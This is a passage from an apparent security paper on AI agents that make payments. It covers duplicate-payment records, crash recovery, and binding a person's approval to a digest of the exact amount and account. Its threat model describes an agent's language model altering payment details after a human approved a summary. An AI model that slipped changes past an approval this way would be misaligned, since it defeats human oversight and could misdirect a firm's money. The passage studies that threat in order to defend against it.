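3. B pays the supplier and changes the entry to "done", with the payment's reference number.
4. If P asks again, B returns that reference number and sends no money.

The record has to survive a restart, and B can't delete entries after five minutes as it can with nonces. At ten payments a second, a year of entries comes to about 315 million, compared with 3,600 in the replay store calculated for DPoP. At 100 bytes each, that is roughly 32 gigabytes. A payment service can store that much, but every payment has to wait for a write to a database that all of B's machines share.

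If B crashes between steps 2 and 3, the entry is still marked "started" and B can't tell whether the money was sent. B could pay the invoice twice by retrying or leave it unpaid by giving up. It has to ask a person to decide or check with the bank, which may be able to answer if B included the same identifier in its payment request.

The hardest decision is what counts as the same action. If B compares only the payee and the amount, it will block an intentional second order of toner. If it compares the whole text, it will miss a repeat in which one word has changed. For invoices, B can compare the invoice number, but P must take that number from the supplier's document. If the language model invents a new order number for each attempt, the record can't be used to identify repeats. P's ordinary software should create the order number once, before the first attempt, and reuse it for every retry.

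### Approving the exact effect

A person's approval can also be applied to something the person didn't see. If the accountant approves "pay the supplier", P can still choose the amount and the account. Even a detailed summary offers little protection if P's language model writes it and the software then signs a different set of fields. Aviv and colleagues list this mismatch as a threat and would allow the trusted surface to sign only the bytes it has displayed.

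Work from October 2026 addresses the problem by binding a person's approval to the exact effect shown. In the running example, the screen would display the result of the action, that 120 euros will leave the firm's account and go to account 4471 for a certain invoice. The approval would then cover a digest of those facts:

Sign(accountant's key; H(120 euros, account 4471, invoice number), nonce, expiry)

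Before paying, B would compute the digest of the payment it is about to make and compare it with the digest in the approval. If P has changed the account since the accountant reviewed the payment, the digests differ and B refuses to pay. B would also have to mark the approval as used so that P could not present it again.

Showing the user the effect can be difficult in practice. You et al. tested what MetaMask, a common cryptocurrency wallet, displayed for payments through an intermediate contract. The screen listed the contract's address as the recipient, and the shop's name did not appear. When the order changed, the only change on the screen was in the nonce, a digest from which no person can read the order. The signature was bound to the right order, but the user could not tell which order that was. A wallet could solve this by receiving the mandate along with the request, recomputing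 the digest itself, and displaying the shop, the order and the amount.
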